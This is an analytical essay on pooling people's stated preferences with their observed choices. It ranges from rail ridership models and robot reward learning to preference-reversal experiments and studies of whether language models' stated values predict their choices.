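Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, set out the method in full. In simplified form, it scores each option with two equations:

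trips: score = b·x + trip constant

survey answers: score = μ × (b·x + survey constant)

Here x holds the features of an option, such as its time and cost, and b holds the weights on those features. Both equations use the same weights. The scores are the inputs to the noisy-choice model.

The scale parameter μ allows for different amounts of noise in the two sources. If a traveler prefers the train to the bus by 2 units, the model predicts they will take the train 88% of the time. With μ at 0.3, it predicts they will choose the train in a survey only 65% of the time, so an unexpected survey answer changes the weights very little. At μ = 1, the two sources are equally noisy.

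The constants allow for bias by raising or lowering each option's appeal by a fixed amount, whatever its time or price. If respondents exaggerate how much they like the bus because it sounds virtuous, the survey constant for the bus can absorb the exaggeration without affecting the weights. But it can't absorb a bias that depends on the price. People who give little thought to fares when no money is at stake will seem not to care about cost, and some of that error will end up in the shared weights. Fitzgerald's coffee example involved a similar bias.

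The researchers then look for the weights, constants and μ that make all the trips and all the survey answers together most probable.

They applied the method to a rail corridor in Japan where 4 of the 26 daily trains had high-grade cars for the same fare. Those 4 trains were always full, and the operator wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and cars if it upgraded more trains. The researchers asked bus and car passengers how they would travel if there were more upgraded trains or if rail travel were 10% faster. They combined 434 of these answers with 255 real trips. The joint model predicted that the upgrade would add about 289,000 rail trips a year to the existing 5.4 million or so, and that faster service would add only about 12,000.

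The low forecast for faster trains comes from averaging two conflicting estimates. The real trips implied that business travelers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, the survey answers implied about 400, and the joint estimate was 560. The estimated μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, which means that in the model the survey answers were about as reliable as the trips.

The published results allow a test of whether the two sources share one set of weights. The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits, and values closer to zero are better. It was −420.43 when each source had its own weights (−149.25 for the trips and −271.18 for the answers) and −427.59 when they shared weights. Twice the difference is 14.3. If the weights were the same in both sources, a value above 11.3 would occur less than 1% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence against the assumption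 that justifies pooling.

The test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats several answers from the same respondent as independent. The conflict may also reflect differences between groups of people, since only bus and car passengers answered the survey, while rail passengers made more than half of the trips.

Morikawa and colleagues reproduced current ridership almost exactly, but this doesn't show that the weights are right, because the trip constants adjust to match the observed share of each kind of transport. Their forecasts also use the trip constants and drop the survey ones, except for services that don't exist yet. That makes sense for predicting ridership, but the method favors actions over words, because where the two differ by a constant, it corrects the survey to match the trips.

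More detailed records of behavior can leave the survey with almost no influence. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, tracked 100 people in Toronto and Montreal with a phone app. After some trips, the app described an alternative and asked whether the traveler would switch to it for a similar future trip. The main joint model used 14,502 trips and 622 of these answers. It estimated μ at 0.298, so the random part was more than three times as large for an answer as for a trip. The information an observation gives about the weights shrinks roughly with the square of μ, so the 622 answers provided about as much information as 55 trips.

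Adding the survey data changed little. The estimated value of an hour's travel time fell from about C$28 to C$26. The models' accuracy on trips set aside for testing was 82.0% with trip data alone and 81.8% with both sources. The survey was still useful for estimating demand for shared e-scooters and e-bikes, which the trip data didn't cover.

Alsaleh and colleagues used the same constants for trips and survey answers, so their model had no separate constant to capture bias in the answers. If people tend to say they will keep doing what they already do, the model may have treated some of that bias as noise. The low μ therefore doesn't show that the answers were mostly random.

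A joint model can also include attitude ratings. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden's *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (2002) treats people's ratings of a service as imperfect signs of hidden attributes, which help explain their choices. Answers to the commuter's questionnaire could similarly be treated as imperfect signs of how much the commuter cares about sustainability.

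*Combining stated and revealed preferences* offers a method that requires less agreement between the sources. People can follow one rule when they answer hypothetical questions and another when they make real choices, as long as the answers capture the hidden traits that affect both. In the retirement example, researchers would compare people who stated the same probabilities but are now in different health, to see how much more often the less healthy ones retire. Researchers use the answers to match similar people, so the answers don't need to be accurate forecasts. However, an exact estimate requires answers and choices from the same people. With separate samples, researchers can only establish a range. The method also estimates an average effect across a population, which is of limited help to an app that serves one commuter.

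### Robots that learn from several kinds of feedback

AI researchers developed a very similar approach to help robots learn from many kinds of human behavior. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat most feedback as a noisy choice, often from options that nobody has written down. To interpret it, researchers specify what the person could have chosen and what each option would mean for the robot's behavior. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing and let it carry on, so the robot can infer that its plan was probably worse than stopping. Likewise, a person who says "Avoid the rug" has chosen that instruction over others they could have given.

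Each kind of feedback has its own β, and the robot multiplies the likelihoods as in the formula above. In tests on small simulated grids, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

These tests used a simplified version without noise, in which each piece of feedback rules out every reward function that disagrees with it. For the commuter, a stated preference for the bus would rule out every sustainability weight below 0.5, and a trip by car would rule out every weight above 0.5, leaving only 0.5 and making the conflict obvious. A few more conflicting choices might leave no weight at all. The researchers avoided this problem by generating all the feedback in each run from one true reward function. A noisy model can always produce a compromise, but the result doesn't show that the sources conflict. Jeon and colleagues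 warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents DemPref, an algorithm that collects demonstrations first and comparisons second. The robot uses the demonstrations to roughly estimate the person's reward weights. It then asks the person to choose between possible movements, selecting questions that should be informative and easy to answer. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, for example, would be useless because people can't tell the difference. The robot stops asking when another answer wouldn't justify the effort of giving it. In simulations and two studies with people and a robot arm, DemPref learned more efficiently than methods that used a single source or a different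 order.

Starting with demonstrations affects only which questions the robot asks. It doesn't give the demonstrations priority, because the likelihoods multiply to the same result in any order.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations can be misleading. They cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. The standard noisy-choice model has no term for this difference, so it treats bold driving as evidence that the person wants a bold car. The robot learns otherwise only if the comparisons outweigh the demonstrations.

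### Tests with one true set of weights

Newer algorithms combine more kinds of feedback. To test them, researchers usually choose a reward function and simulate every demonstration, comparison and rating from it. This lets them check whether the algorithm recovered that function, but it also means the sources can contradict each other only through noise.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, an algorithm that turns comparisons, and demonstrations of both good and bad behavior, into rankings. A good demonstration ranks above the learning program's current behavior, and a bad one ranks below it. The algorithm then looks for one reward function that fits all the rankings. In four simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, it clearly beat the usual approach of training on demonstrations and then on comparisons.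 More kinds of feedback did not always help. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two of the tasks, comparisons with good demonstrations in the third, and the full mixture in the fourth.

Brown and colleagues also prove that if the algorithm's loss, a measure of how badly the reward function fits the feedback, is below about 0.69, the reward function agrees with every piece of feedback. This could help detect conflict, because contradictory feedback would keep the loss from falling below that level. But ordinary noise can do the same, and one can't tell from a high loss which source is wrong.

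*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor interrupts a task that is going badly. Each type has its own likelihood. For example, the chance of a stop rises as mistakes accumulate. A neural network then estimates the reward function behind all the feedback and the uncertainty in each part of the estimate. In the table, a program trained on the true reward function scores 100, and one that acts at random scores 0.

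| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Ratings only | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 100 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 95 |
| Swinging up a jointed pendulum | 74 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 94 |

The mixture did best or tied for best in four of the six tasks, but it also had more feedback to learn from. When the researchers kept the total amount of feedback equal, mixtures still matched or beat the best single type on the last three tasks, though on the grids a single informative type often did better.

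Baur and colleagues say their method removes the need to choose how much weight to give each type of feedback. But someone still has to set the noise level for each type, or supply a plausible range from which the system can estimate it. These noise levels can determine the result, as they did with the commuter's answer and trip.

The researchers also tested what happens when these assumptions are wrong, for example when feedback is noisier than the system expects. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the mixture kept at least 90% of its normal score on the first two grids. With faulty demonstrations, it kept only 38% and 50%. These figures are rough because they come from ten runs each. The system also had only one demonstration to learn from. Still, the result is a concern in the commuter's case, because the commuter's trips are demonstrations. If a system overestimates how reliably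 people act on their values, adding other evidence may not correct the error.

Even the faulty feedback came from the same true reward function as the rest, and no simulated person consistently said one thing and did another. Baur and colleagues leave feedback from real people, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid conflict over the weights by using each source for a different purpose. The system first learns what each value means from comparisons that cover one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, and by how much. It then infers each driver's weights from behavior alone. The comparisons contain no information about how much a driver cares about sustainability, so they can't contradict the driver's routes on that point.

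The researchers tested this on simulated firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving as many people as possible. The system recovered the weights they gave these two values to within 0.002. This was easier than learning from real people would be, because the researchers gave the system each agent's complete pattern of behavior instead of a limited number of observations.

On the Shanghai road network, the system reproduced the simulated drivers' route choices perfectly but got some of their weights wrong. One driver put no weight on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The system estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in the simulation also tended to take less fuel to drive, so a driver who cared about fuel often chose the same route as one who cared about time. The error is harmless on those roads, but it could lead to bad recommendations where the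 fastest route takes more fuel. Asking the driver to choose between saving time and saving fuel could resolve the ambiguity. Transport economists use surveys in the same way.

The simulated drivers were designed to act on their values, and other factors could only break ties. With real drivers, the system would mistake habits for values, as the noisy-choice model can with the commuter.

### Pooling the commuter's evidence

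The questionnaire put the commuter's weight on sustainability at 0.70. Suppose this figure has a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.15. The trips implied a weight of 0.33. If β is 4, chance variation over 20 trips would produce an error of about 0.07, so a standard deviation of 0.10 for this estimate leaves some room for uncertainty about β.

If the errors follow a bell curve and the prior favors no particular weight, the pooled estimate is a weighted average. Each source counts in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, which is about 44 for the questionnaire and 100 for the trips:

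pooled weight = (44 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.33) / 144 = 0.44

standard deviation = √(1/144) = 0.08

Convenience still comes first, with a probability of about 75%. The estimate uses both sources and gives more weight to the one with the smaller error, as the pooling view recommends.

But the pooled estimate is more certain than either source, even though the two disagree. Extra certainty is justified when two independent sources roughly match. Here they differ by 0.37, about twice the typical difference that their errors would produce. The pooled estimate's standard deviation doesn't depend on that difference, as the next table shows for three possible questionnaire results.

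| Questionnaire | Trips | Pooled weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

The system is equally confident in the first row, where the sources almost agree, and in the last, where they contradict each other sharply. In the middle row, it would put the chance that the true weight is 0.70 or higher at about 1 in 1,000, even though the commuter's answers gave 0.70.

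The compromise weight of 0.44 may be wrong for the commuter. At β = 4, it predicts about 8 bus trips in 20 days, while the stated weight predicts 17 and the commuter took 4. It is too low if the commuter meant what they said and drives out of habit, and too high if they like driving and gave the answer that sounded responsible. Averaging works well only if both figures are off by chance, perhaps because the commuter rushed through the questionnaire and then had several rainy mornings.

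More trips wouldn't solve this problem. If the commuter keeps taking the bus one day in five for 200 days, the standard deviation of the trip estimate falls to 0.03, the pooled weight drops to 0.34, and the questionnaire hardly matters. But if the commuter drives out of habit, the estimate from 200 trips is just as biased as the one from 20.

A constant like those in the transport models could account for the habit. If the model gives the car a bonus of 0.75 units because the commuter is used to driving, the trips fit the stated weight of 0.70 exactly. Using a constant to lower the questionnaire score by 0.37 would make the score fit the trips' weight of 0.33 just as well. If the trips varied more, for instance because the bus was faster on some days, they could help separate habit from the weight on sustainability. Because the commuter's trips don't vary, someone has to decide which source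 to correct.

Transport economists correct the survey because they want to forecast trips. An app meant to help the commuter live by their stated priorities would have reason to correct the trip data instead. Unlike methods built for contradictory sources, the standard formula returns 0.44 with a small error, so the app would have no reason to ask the commuter which correction is right.

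## The view that the person should settle the conflict

A pooling system treats the commuter's questionnaire and trips as two measurements of the same hidden weights. A fifth view holds that these weights may not exist, because people often have no finished ranking of their values and form one only when someone asks. On this view, a system that finds a conflict between what a person says and does should show it to them and let them settle it.

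For example, an app could tell the commuter that they ranked sustainability above convenience but drove on 16 of the last 20 working days, and ask what it should plan for. The commuter might tell it to go by the questionnaire or by the trips, or might say they want the bus on dry days and the car when they are late. That last answer was in neither the questionnaire nor the trip record. It resembles the "it depends" answer that language models often give when researchers allow it.

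### Preferences that form when someone asks

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The pooling view resembles the first umpire's, but Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire's view best.

Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on how a researcher asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

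| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

They asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a fixed value for each bet should ask more for the one they chose. But 127 students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so indifference doesn't explain the contradictions.

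Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above what the bets were worth and the safe bets 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so other features matter more. In a second experiment, the size of the possible loss affected people's choices but not their prices.

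Such a pattern can cost people money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, but in his last round of pricing he valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. Suppose he owns the safe bet and will trade at his own prices. An experimenter could buy it from him for 400 points, sell him the long shot for 550, and then offer to swap the long shot for the safe bet, which he prefers. He would end up with the bet he started with and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle.

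Reversals also occur without gambling. Slovic describes an experiment with two delayed payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. Of the participants, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% set a higher price on the later one. People seem to focus on the amount of money when setting a price and to give the wait more weight when choosing. They may likewise consider different things when answering questions about each value separately than when choosing between two conflicting values.

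In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear. They added special incentives and tested a list of other explanations, but the reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated them in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have helped people discover what they wanted, or the penalties may only have taught them to give consistent answers.

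These experiments support the view that people construct their preferences when asked, but only for close decisions. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets with almost equal average payoffs, and few people would need to construct a preference between $4 and $400. The commuter may have a definite view that safety matters more than saving 50 cents, but no settled view on whether sustainability matters more than convenience.

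### Ratings and comparisons in AI training

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. They can ask people to rate each answer separately or to compare two answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers, from people and from GPT-3.5, and checked whether the answer rated higher also won the comparison.

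| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. Ties are common with ratings because two decent answers can both get a 5 out of 7. When both formats produced a winner, they picked different winners about a third of the time. Some of that conflict is probably due to differences between annotators rather than formats. When four people compared the same answers, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

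The choice between ratings and comparisons still mattered in practice. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. A developer's conclusion about which training data was better would therefore have depended on how people judged the results.

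Newer models have the same problem, especially with close decisions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models score answers separately and compare them in pairs. The most consistent model was GPT-5-Chat, whose scores agreed with its comparisons 78% of the time when the answers came from models of very different ability, but only 42% when they all came from one model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave pairs of answers scores that differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when asked to compare them, and often changed its pick when asked again.

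In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a closer parallel to the betting experiments. They gave six models a short description of what someone wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. The models estimated the most that person would pay for each option and, separately, how much the price of one option would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $200 for room A, which costs $150, and up to $260 for room B, which costs $190. Room B is then the better deal by $20. If the model also estimates that B would have to become $15 cheaper to match A, the implied preference has reversed.

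Clear reversals occurred in 1 of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8, the most of the six models. Much more often, the two methods gave significantly different amounts but ranked the same offer higher. Betting experiments with people usually produce reversals 40% to 50% of the time, but they use pairs designed to cause them, so the models' lower rates don't show that models are more consistent than people.

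*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for getting the overall ranking right. A system that only needs to know which of someone's values rank near the top may not have to ask about every close pair. The commuter's conflict is harder to dismiss because the app must trade off the same two values every morning.

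Feng and colleagues also made models more consistent by having them write down their criteria once for each question and then apply those criteria to every pair of answers. The models' reversals in response to reordered answers fell by 16.1%, and contradictions across whole sets of answers fell by 11.0%. Settling on a standard first therefore helps somewhat, at least for models, but these results don't show that the standard was a good one.

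### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

In the late 1960s Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, tested what happens when people see a contradiction in their own values. Students ranked 18 values and gave their views on civil rights. The control group then left. The others saw that earlier students had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second table showed that opponents of civil rights ranked equality especially low, and the experimenter suggested that they wanted freedom only for themselves. The students compared all this with their own answers.

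Rokeach reported in 1971 that 15 to 17 months after this single session, the students who saw the tables ranked equality about 2.7 places higher than they had at first, compared with 0.3 places in the control group. Behavior changed too. Three to five months after the session, both groups received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, inviting them to join for a dollar. More than twice as many students responded in the group that had seen the tables as in the control group.

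Schwartz, the psychologist behind the list of ten values, later used the method for weight loss. In a study of 87 overweight adults published in 1988, he and Inbar-Saban told one group that people who succeed in losing weight value wisdom more than happiness, while people who fail do the opposite. Of the other participants, some joined a discussion group and the rest received no treatment. Those told about the values lost more weight over two months than the others, and the loss persisted for another year.

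These experiments are the best evidence that a revised value can affect what people do long afterward. But they don't show that people settled the conflict for themselves, because the researchers had decided which value the students should rank higher. A student could have removed the contradiction by ranking freedom lower, or by deciding that civil rights mattered less than they had thought. The experimenter's comments made both options unattractive. The students also learned what their peers thought, so some may have changed to fit in or to stand apart from a group that looked selfish.

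### Compass: reflecting while browsing

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a gentler approach on YouTube Shorts. Its browser extension lets people write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and prompts them to reconsider as they browse. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension prompts them to decide whether to avoid video games. It also checks whether borderline videos fit a preference and shows summaries of what the person has been watching.

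Compass then hides unwanted videos from the feed, inserts wanted ones, and plays and likes similar videos in a background tab so that YouTube recommends more of them.

Eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the prompts, for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days. The second group could write the same kinds of preferences but had to open a separate page to revise them or adjust the feed again.

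| Average per person | With Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on that content | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Background adjustments to the feed | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The seven people without prompts made only one revision between them, and one of them forgot the tool existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Compass didn't significantly change how much unwanted content people saw. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences weren't significant either. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive because the groups were small.

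The improvement in the feed may have come more from automation than from reflection. Compass made over three times as many background adjustments and also inserted 107 videos directly. Its users' feeds matched their preferences well from the start and then stayed about the same. If repeated reflection had helped, the benefit should have grown as people revised their preferences. A fairer test of reflection would give both groups the same automatic adjustments but show the prompts to only one.

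The watch-time result is also weaker evidence of changed behavior than it seems. Wanted videos made up about half of what Compass users saw, so they would have taken up about half the watch time even if people watched everything equally. Only the remaining 9 percentage points might reflect people's own choices. Most of the preferences also concerned topics, such as Beatles history, rather than broader questions, such as how much time to spend watching.

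### Values inferred from conversations

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) let people compare their own account of their values with an outside one. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a language model called Day for about a month, mostly about everyday life, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. A model then read each person's chats and answered the same questions as if it were that person.

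The two sets of value scores correlated at about 0.58. Across values, an average of 63.6% of the model's answers were within one point of the person's own on the six-point scale, compared with the 44% expected from two random answers.

Participants then saw two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the one based on their own answers, and five preferred the model's. Afterward, they could read the model's reasons for every answer, and some decided their own answers had been wrong. One had misread several questions, and another thought she had picked too many middle options.

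A third participant said that caring for nature was important to her, but the model inferred that it wasn't. She accepted that the inference had some merit, because she cared about nature but did little for it. In her case, the comparison revealed a value-behavior gap that the questionnaire alone would have missed.

Other participants gave in to weak arguments. One had rated his country's security as important. The model generated an argument that it wasn't important to him because he never thought about it, although the only evidence was that the subject had never come up in the chats. After reading the argument, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." But another participant laughed when the model used his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't value wealth.

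The study can't show whether the corrections were improvements, because Yun and colleagues didn't check them against later behavior. The chats were also mostly people's own descriptions of their lives, so the study compared deliberate statements with casual ones rather than with actions.

### Effort, steering and new gaps

This view requires people to reflect, and their attention is limited. The Compass results suggest that few people will revise their preferences unless a system prompts them, but constant prompts would be tiresome. Defenders can reply that Compass users rated their version as easy to use as the other group rated theirs, and dismissed fewer prompts as the study went on. A system can also save its questions for conflicts that matter, but choosing those conflicts is hard. In the energy consultation, asking the most inconsistent participants first did no better than asking participants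 at random.

A more serious problem for this view is that the system can steer the person's answer. If people form preferences when asked, they also form their answer to "How would you like to settle this?" when asked, and the wording can affect it. An app could tell the commuter, "You said you care about the planet, but you keep driving," or it could say, "Your settings don't match how you travel. Would you like to update them?" The first wording makes driving look like a failure, while the second makes the questionnaire look out of date. A company that sells bus passes would have a financial reason to use the first.

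Defenders answer that no method is neutral. A system that silently follows the trips also favors one side of the conflict, and the commuter can't object to a decision they never see. Yun and colleagues recommend asking people for their view before showing them the model's conclusion, giving reasons for and against that conclusion, and showing the evidence. These precautions are sensible, but the study didn't test whether they work. An app could also ask the question both ways on different days. If the commuter's answer changes with the wording, they haven't settled the conflict yet.

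Even a well-considered answer is another statement, and behavior may not match it. Suppose the commuter decides that sustainability and convenience matter equally, so the stated weight on sustainability falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The next month they take the bus on 5 of 20 days instead of 4. At β = 4, those trips imply a weight of 0.36, up from 0.33. The gap has shrunk from 0.37 to 0.14, almost entirely because the stated weight fell. A system that measured success by the size of the gap would therefore reward people for giving up on their goals.

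One reply is that the commuter's revised answer is more honest, which is worth having even if they travel exactly as before. Another is to ask the commuter for a decision instead of a number. Compass users' preferences changed what appeared in the feed, so they didn't have to resist unwanted videos one at a time. The commuter could similarly let the app buy a weekly bus pass or set an earlier alarm on dry days. Their answer would then change the situation in which they choose each morning, and they could cancel the arrangement if they didn't like it.

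## Which source better predicts later choices? Tests on language models

One way to compare someone's words with their actions is to see which better predicts what they do next. This is slow with people because researchers have to wait for the later choices. Participants who remember their answers may also try to live up to them. A language model can answer thousands of questions, each with no memory of its earlier answers. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models for about $800, while Huang and colleagues spent $1,303 on a two-hour survey of 55 people. Researchers can also change one detail of a choice they give a model and keep everything else the same.

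Results for models may not hold for people. A model's "later choice" is usually an answer to another prompt, while a person's may come months afterward, when their circumstances have changed. Companies also replace their models often, so the scores below apply only to the models named.

### What counts as behavior

Wang and colleagues object that the models in *Alignment Revisited* never faced a real decision. A second weakness is that some of the study's general questions are about other people. One is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the follow-up, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and must choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is better looking. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still pick Veronica without contradicting itself.

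The share of answers favoring a given principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general and the specific questions. Some of that change probably comes from questions like Peter's rather than from a gap between words and actions.

The objection about real decisions applies to most research on this question, in which a model picks an option in an imagined situation and the choice has no consequences. A few studies come closer to actual conduct by testing how models advise users or refuse requests, which are real acts for a language model because it does them in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues went further and made each model carry out the task it chose.

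### Comparing value profiles

Huang and colleagues built their dataset, ValAct-15K, from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about subjects such as work, money and relationships. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five questions with four options each.

The study tested ten models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5. Of the 55 people recruited, 47 passed the attention checks, and each of those 47 answered at least 107 questions about the posts.

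The correlations between questionnaire answers and choices, 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, compare each group's average profiles, so each rests on only ten data points, one per value. The 95% range for the human correlation is about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with anything from no link to a strong one, and the difference between people and models means little.

People were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated five questions with the options reordered, participants chose the same action 69.4% of the time. If their other choices were spread evenly over the remaining options, even someone who knew each person's favorite action could predict only about 83% of their choices. But this inconsistency doesn't explain the low correlation, because each value was an option in about 43 of a person's questions, and random variation largely cancels out over that many choices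 and 47 people.

A more likely cause is that some of the options were better advice. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, as did those of almost any two models. When people and ten models from different companies all favor the same values, the wording of the options is probably the reason. In a post about debt, for example, the action written to express security may be more sensible than the one written to express hedonism, so even someone who puts pleasure first might choose it. Individual people differed much more from one another, with correlations as low as −0.79. A better test would check whether a person's questionnaire answers predict how their choices differ from the average.

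Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models about values in particular settings. Their framework, ValueActionLens, pairs each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics, such as health and religion, and covers 56 of the values on Schwartz's list in every pairing. Each model first rates its agreement with a value in one of these settings, then, in a separate session, chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. The dataset's 14,784 actions give 7,392 comparisons between a rating and a choice for each model.

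The main metric was the F1 score for "disagree" answers, which measures how well the values a model rejects in its statements match those it rejects in its choices. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 in American settings and 0.47 in Philippine ones.

These scores look poor, yet statements and choices matched in 81% to 86% of comparisons. The match rate is high because the models endorsed most values, both in words and in choices. F1 can still be low because it counts only the minority they rejected. A fairer standard is a rule that ignores what the model says and always predicts the action expressing the value. The published figures are enough to estimate how often that rule would be wrong.

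| Model | Wrong when predicting from statements | Wrong when always predicting "agree" (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.1% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 16.3% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 19.2% | 3% |

Models usually choose the action that expresses a value, so a very crude rule for predicting their choices from behavior is to assume they always will. The statements of five of the seven models predicted their choices only slightly better than this rule. GPT-3.5-turbo's statements did far worse than the rule. It stated disagreement with a value in about 1,500 comparisons but chose the rejecting action in only about 190.

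### Stated and inferred costs in medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues compared the two sources more directly, by testing whether a model's stated trade-offs or its inferred ones better match its decisions. They used GPT-5 (at High and Minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

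Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 20%. It says that a missed illness is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and that deferring is twice as bad as a false alarm. The expected costs are then:

- **Diagnose illness:** 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- **Rule it out:** 0.2 × 10 = 2
- **Defer:** 2

The model should diagnose illness according to the costs it stated. If it defers instead, costs of 3 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring would fit its decision better, because deferring would then have the lowest total, at 0.5 compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for the other two options. The researchers estimated the costs that best explained all of a model's decisions, then counted how often each set of costs led to the model's actual decision.

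| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the specific case | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5 High | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs predicted its choices less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would match 33% of the time. Llama 4 Scout's stated costs for each case predicted its choices almost as well as the inferred costs did.

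This comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they had used to estimate them. The advantage is probably small, since they estimated only two cost ratios for each model. A larger concern is that the models deferred almost every time in some tasks. A deferral cost near zero would match all those decisions, but so would the rule "always defer", from which we can infer very little about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

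The researchers also used the earlier decisions to predict how much telling the models which costs to use would improve the results, measured by those costs. Predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56, so the inferred costs were of some use in a new situation.

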